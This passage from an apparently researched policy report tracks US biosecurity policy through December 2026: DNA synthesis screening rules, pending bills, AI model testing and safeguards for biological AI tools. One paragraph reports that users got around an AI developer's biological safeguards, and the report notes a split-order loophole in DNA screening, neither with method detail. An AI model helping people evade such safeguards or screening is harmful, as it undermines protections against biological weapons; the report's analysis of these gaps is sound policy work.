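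Some of this research could help indirectly. A chatbot that resists manipulation is harder to use for weapons advice, and better control methods might restrain an AI agent running laboratory equipment. The research would help much less with biological AI tools that developers publish in full. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House encouraged open release and called the choice of whether to do it "fundamentally up to the developer".

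The plan's testing provisions do not clearly fill the gap either, because they refer to "frontier" systems, which usually means the largest general-purpose models. Hopkins notes that biological models are smaller but may have more worrying biological abilities because of their training data. She thinks a very small number deserve CAISI's attention, and suggests choosing them by training data, range of uses and ease of use with other models, as well as by size. The plan does not call for this, though it does not prevent CAISI from doing it.

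In the plan, the White House also supports expanding the technology that NTI | bio had hoped to make safer. It recommends investing in automated laboratories, including for biology, that scientists can operate over the internet. It also recommends setting quality standards for biological data used to train AI and considering a program to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land. The sequencing data would be "a valuable resource in training future biological foundation models", which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks.

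These projects could be very useful for medicine and agriculture, and most of the genomes on federal land are harmless, but a small part of the data poses a risk. Hopkins suggests leaving potential pandemic pathogens out of the sequencing program or restricting access to their data. It also warns that automated laboratories could quickly generate new datasets on how viruses spread or evade immunity. The plan's closest proposal is for secure computing facilities where researchers could use restricted federal data, but the plan does not say that dangerous biological data should be restricted.

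The plan differs most clearly from the submission on safeguards research. NTI | bio wanted this research because biological AI tools and laboratory agents were advancing. The White House proposed to speed up their development and left the safeguards to general AI research.

### International work: screening with allies, suspicion of AI governance

The White House agreed that domestic screening rules were not enough, calling it "essential to work with allies and partners to ensure international adoption" as screening tools, policies and enforcement matured. However, this statement is in the introduction to the biosecurity section, and none of the three recommendations below it assigns the job to the State Department or anybody else. The wording also suggests that diplomacy would come after the domestic system was working. A focus on allies leaves open what to do about China and its many DNA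 suppliers.

The disagreement was larger over AI, where NTI | bio had asked the United States to lead international efforts on safety and security. Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the White House complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct. It wanted US diplomats to advocate approaches that encourage innovation, reflect American values and oppose authoritarian influence. This would involve US leadership, but much of it would go into resisting rules. CAISI had already received similar instructions in June.

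NTI | bio also hoped international standards would create a level playing field for US companies. The Action Plan uses almost the same phrase about export controls, calling for allies to restrict sales as strictly as the United States does. It does not apply the argument to DNA suppliers, although the argument fits them at least as well.

### Did the submission influence the plan?

The White House may have taken the overlapping ideas on screening and testing from NTI | bio, or it may have reached them another way. NITRD (2025), the federal office that helped run the consultation, counts 10,068 responses, and other organizations with biological expertise had made similar requests.

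In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 15 March submission, *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) asked the administration to have "AISI or its equivalent" develop biosecurity tests and to preserve the screening Framework. They also wanted investment in data, computing power and training people who understand both AI and biology. The center ran a website that helped laboratories and suppliers comply with the Framework, and it was receiving many questions about whether the rule still applied. So they wanted the administration to reaffirm the Framework and extend the deadline by a couple of months.

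EBRC (2025) also supported the Framework, and wanted a federal agency or outside partner to develop ways to verify how well suppliers screen, especially for AI-designed sequences. It requested continued funding for AISI and thresholds for harmful abilities in biological design tools. It also proposed a partnership for the biotechnology industry to share information about threats, modeled on the centers that companies in other industries use to warn each other about security problems.

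The plan and NTI | bio's submission agree in general but differ in the details. The plan's main additions on screening were data sharing among suppliers and enforcement in place of attestation. NTI | bio had asked for neither, and EBRC's proposals on verification and information sharing come closer to both. The White House also did not adopt NTI | bio's most distinctive requests, the two-year cycle and research on guardrails for biological AI. If officials had worked from NTI | bio's text, at least one of its more unusual ideas would probably have survived.

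Other groups also saw their own ideas in the administration's AI policies. Hopkins lists several of the plan's provisions among the Johns Hopkins center's main recommendations, but also notes that the funding and enforcement parts of the screening provision mirror the May order. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, was "heartened" to find many of its issues reflected in the administration's AI orders (IST 2025). Such resemblances do not show whose comment, if any, influenced the administration.

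Ball joined OSTP in mid-April, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*, a month after the consultation closed. By his account, the draft was about 75% similar to the final version by late April, and he spent most of the remaining time working through it with agencies. He told Statecraft that he had found many comments helpful and a few "extremely useful", citing advice on electricity for data centers as an example. But he had done most of the research behind the plan before he entered the White House. On the Lawfare podcast, he said the drafters had turned down "a lot of great ideas" from the public comments to keep the plan short and focused.

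The comments did matter to the drafting, but Ball did not connect any of them to the biosecurity section. The absence of a citation proves little, because respondents had agreed that the government could reuse their text without attribution. The draft was mostly complete a few days before President Trump signed the May order, but the screening passage could have been in it already or been added from the order later.

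The simplest explanation for the match on screening is that the plan continued existing policy. Since the 2024 Framework, the government had required federally funded laboratories to buy from suppliers that screen, and the May order renewed that policy 11 weeks before the plan appeared. NTI | bio's comment may have helped to persuade officials to keep it, as may the comments from Johns Hopkins and EBRC. The case for influence is stronger for a 2015 report co-written by Sarah Carter, who also signed NTI | bio's comment. It explained how federal purchasing could push DNA companies to screen, eight years before President Biden's order made that government policy.

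## What the government carried out by December 2026

President Trump's order of May 2025 gave OSTP 90 days, until early August, to revise or replace the 2024 Framework. The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. The policy gives NTI | bio much of what it wanted on DNA orders, and in some respects more, but it still covers only federally funded laboratories.

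### The wait for a new rule

More than a year after the president told his staff to rewrite the rule on nucleic acid synthesis screening, laboratories still had the old one. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace the Framework, but gave no date. In a June letter (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026), the senator asked OSTP whether any agency was considering tighter rules on synthetic DNA and what new powers OSTP needed from Congress. The letter cited a web archive's copy of the Framework.

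The delay probably reduced safety somewhat, as well as clarity. Under the Framework, suppliers were to begin screening pieces of 50 nucleotides, instead of 200, on 13 October 2026, three weeks before the new policy appeared. The new policy also sets the threshold at 50 but takes full effect only in October 2027, so the stricter check could arrive a year later than OSTP planned in 2024.

### How the 2026 policy works

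The obligation still falls on the buyer. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". Under the Framework, a supplier qualified by signing a statement about itself, but now the government will check suppliers before they qualify.

NIST will write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will then verify "screeners", the services that compare orders with that list. A supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a verified screener, confirm who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep its records for at least eight years, up from three. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that DNA makers,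 equipment manufacturers and outside vendors can meet these conditions jointly. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of suppliers that qualify.

Hayley Severance, who signed the 2025 comment, and her colleague Jake Jordan assessed the policy a week after its release in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* They call the system workable and particularly like NIST's authority to "red-team" screeners and suppliers by sending test orders like those an attacker might place. The Framework lacked this outside check, and NTI | bio had not specifically requested it in March 2025.

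Reports of suspicious orders will now reach the government by two routes. The screener reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it could not resolve with the customer. A supplier therefore can't hide a flagged order from the government to keep a good customer.

The new policy also sets much stricter rules for benchtop synthesizers, again going further than NTI | bio's comment. It requires the machine itself to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, but allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

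The penalties come from the May 2025 order, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will therefore have good reason to stop individual laboratories from buying DNA themselves, or at least to monitor their purchases closely.

NTI | bio proposed a two-year review cycle, but the policy calls for a review at least every four years, as the order did. The longer interval matters less than it would have under the Framework, because NIST now has a standing duty to maintain the list and the algorithm and can presumably update them between reviews. It matters more for the parts that NIST cannot change alone, such as which buyers the policy covers.

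### What the critics say

In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that three American specialists gave *Science* magazine mixed but mostly favorable opinions of the policy. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins, considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

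Esvelt's main technical objection is to the 50-nucleotide threshold, because someone could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them into a dangerous sequence. This takes skill, so the loophole is most useful to experts, but experts are also the people most likely to succeed with the later steps. Esvelt also finds some of the policy's key wording vague and expects it to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

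Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence, and that the policy applies only in the United States. She also worries about benchtop machines that laboratories already own, which the new controls don't cover. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for these machines but does not require it. NTI's praise for the benchtop rules is fair for future sales, but the older machines could remain in use for years.

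Funding may be the most serious problem. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without knowing whether it will be funded. The phase-in lasts 340 days. NIST cannot verify screeners until it issues its standards, and no supplier can qualify without verified screeners. NIST did not finish its work on conformity checks under President Biden's order, which is a discouraging precedent.

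Laboratories need the public list of suppliers, but attackers could also use it to find companies that may not screen, as they could with the public statements under the Framework. Some unlisted companies will screen anyway, but an unlisted company is still less likely to screen than one picked at random.

### Private buyers and the case for a law

That problem would shrink if every supplier had to screen, but the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It includes a hope that implementation will encourage screening of all orders, which Severance and Jordan dismiss as an aspiration with no enforcement mechanism. Suppliers that serve both covered and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

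The White House acknowledges in the policy's preamble that responsible companies have had to compete with companies that skip safeguards. In 2025, NTI | bio made that argument only about foreign competitors. Severance and Jordan now apply it to domestic competitors, and say that major US synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the entire US market.

On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for companies that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or that sell synthesis equipment, to people in the United States.

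| | 2024 Framework | 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Laboratories spending federal life-science money | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Suppliers to the US market, plus buyers with federal funds |
| How a supplier qualifies | Signs its own statement | Uses a NIST-verified screener and meets federal standards | Passes audits, with red-team tests at random intervals |
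| Shortest piece screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides | Not specified |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years | Not specified |
| Review | Considered every two years, or as appropriate | At least every four years | At least every two years |

S. 3741 would put the main penalties on suppliers. The attorney general could sue a company that broke the rules for up to $750,000, or an individual for up to $500,000. This makes more sense than relying only on penalties for laboratories, because laboratories mostly don't know how carefully their suppliers screen. A large company might tolerate a $750,000 penalty, though, so the threat of losing its certification could matter more.

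To catch split orders, the bill would also require that suppliers be able to submit information about suspicious sequences to a shared system that protects customers' privacy and can recognize fragments ordered from different companies. Melissa Hopkins had proposed something similar after the Action Plan came out. To limit the burden on industry, the bill would let suppliers offer faster review to universities with good records and skip customer checks for products that are clearly harmless.

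The bill's definition of a supplier would apparently exclude DNA resellers that make none themselves and companies that sell only to foreign customers. Severance and Jordan want a law that covers all providers and resellers, and both domestic and foreign sales.

The campaign became much more visible on 3 June, when supporters published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory for synthetic DNA and the equipment that makes it. NSCEB (2026), the biotechnology commission that NTI | bio had advised in 2024, counted 69 signers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of US companies that make DNA. Dean Ball went to FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter, after drafting the Action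 Plan.

The AI companies' support is useful, but they would have to do little themselves, since the duty would fall on a different industry. The DNA makers' signatures are stronger evidence that the proposal is practical, although companies that already screen would also benefit if their competitors had to. Mehta and Hopkins cite industry support as one source of the policy's momentum, and warn of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

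Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, also signed the letter. The next day, she argued that voluntary screening leaves dangerous gaps and asked for clear national standards. By November, Severance and Jordan were asking Congress for binding rules on all suppliers, with a review every two years and NIST tests that include AI-designed sequences. In 20 months, NTI had gone from requesting a condition on federal grants to requesting a law for the whole market. NTI | bio had already asked for universal screening in April 2024, together with three other organizations.

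A second bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced in the House on 31 August with support from both parties. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), lists it as being with the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Severance and Jordan want the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

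Another bill has advanced further but would do less. In July 2026, the House passed H.R. 3029, on NIST's standards for DNA screening, and sent it to the Senate. BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) lists $5 million a year for NIST. The money could help with the funding problem Endy identified, but better standards alone would not oblige private buyers or their suppliers to use them.

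Until Congress acts, a future president can rewrite the 2026 policy as easily as President Trump replaced the 2024 one.

### AI testing

NTI | bio's second request was a bigger role for AISI, which became CAISI in June 2025. By mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law creating broad regulatory powers over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). CAISI therefore still needed a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

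NIST, CAISI's parent agency, now has more leverage over DNA screening than CAISI has over AI. A supplier whose screener fails NIST's tests stands to lose its federally funded customers, while an AI developer whose model does badly in CAISI's tests faces no comparable penalty under federal law. The screening policy could also make it harder for CAISI to build biological expertise if the two programs compete for the same few specialists and limited budget.

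In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had got around its biological safeguards, including measures to block users in certain parts of the world. Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not claim they meant harm. The case provides little evidence about how well Anthropic's safeguards would stop an attacker, but it shows that determined users can get around them.

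Anthropic proposed in June that leading developers be required to test for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. This proposal goes well beyond NTI | bio's 2025 comment and is close to the joint position of April 2024. In the Senate, S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and it includes measures against the use of AI to develop biological and chemical weapons.

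### Safeguards for biological AI tools

The government's July 2026 policy on high-risk life-science research covers some work that uses AI but mostly does not restrict the AI tools themselves. The policy, which also stems from the May 2025 order, restricts "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It applies when scientists plan to make or modify a computer-designed organism that meets this definition. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even if that work produces software that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern.

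A federally funded scientist may therefore develop a model capable of designing a more dangerous virus, but the policy can stop the scientist from building the virus. There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there, since many computer designs would not work and a ban on models could delay useful research. But the July policy does little to address NTI | bio's third request, which was about what happens when a model reaches other people, who may not take federal money or care about federal policy.

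Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, on the policy's principles. He wants risks assessed and monitored throughout biomedical research, and researchers, institutions and funders held accountable for reporting them. Scientists were less sure what the policy would mean in practice. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that vague wording would cause confusion. NTI made much the same complaint about the order in 2025.

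The screening policy isn't directed at tool developers either. The Congressional Research Service notes that its duties fall on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on the people who build biological design software. NIST's existing program on synthetic DNA comes closer to NTI | bio's request because it also studies ways to reduce the risks from AI design tools. The program is well suited to this work, since the same staff can check whether a new tool produces sequences that screeners miss. But it falls well short of the "aggressive research agenda" that NTI | bio wanted, which included pilots at the developers.

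Google DeepMind developed a promising safeguard called SynthID Bio, which puts a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a proof of concept that could give DNA suppliers more confidence about what they ship. A watermark can help a supplier recognize designs only from models whose developers add one, so its value will depend on how many developers adopt it.

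### International work

The screening policy could influence foreign companies without a treaty. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that US requirements may spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. The Framework had already had this effect on one German supplier. But as Gronvall notes, the policy does not apply outside the United States, so a foreign supplier with no federally funded American customers can ignore it. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have been pursuing their own screening initiatives.

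The most notable development on AI involved China, which NTI | bio had not mentioned in 2025. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent indicated that the two countries would begin talks on AI safety, including how to keep terrorists from misusing AI. Wormuth wanted biosecurity high on that agenda. In September 2026, according to Axios, the United States announced a formal dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These talks differ from the approach of the Action Plan, which treated China mainly as a rival to counter.

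NTI has its own connection to China through the AIxBio Global Forum, an international group it runs on the risks where AI and biology meet. The forum has a working group on evaluations with Concordia AI, an AI safety organization based in Beijing. Specialists in the working group can work out which biological tests are worth running and how to compare the results, but they cannot make developers run the tests.
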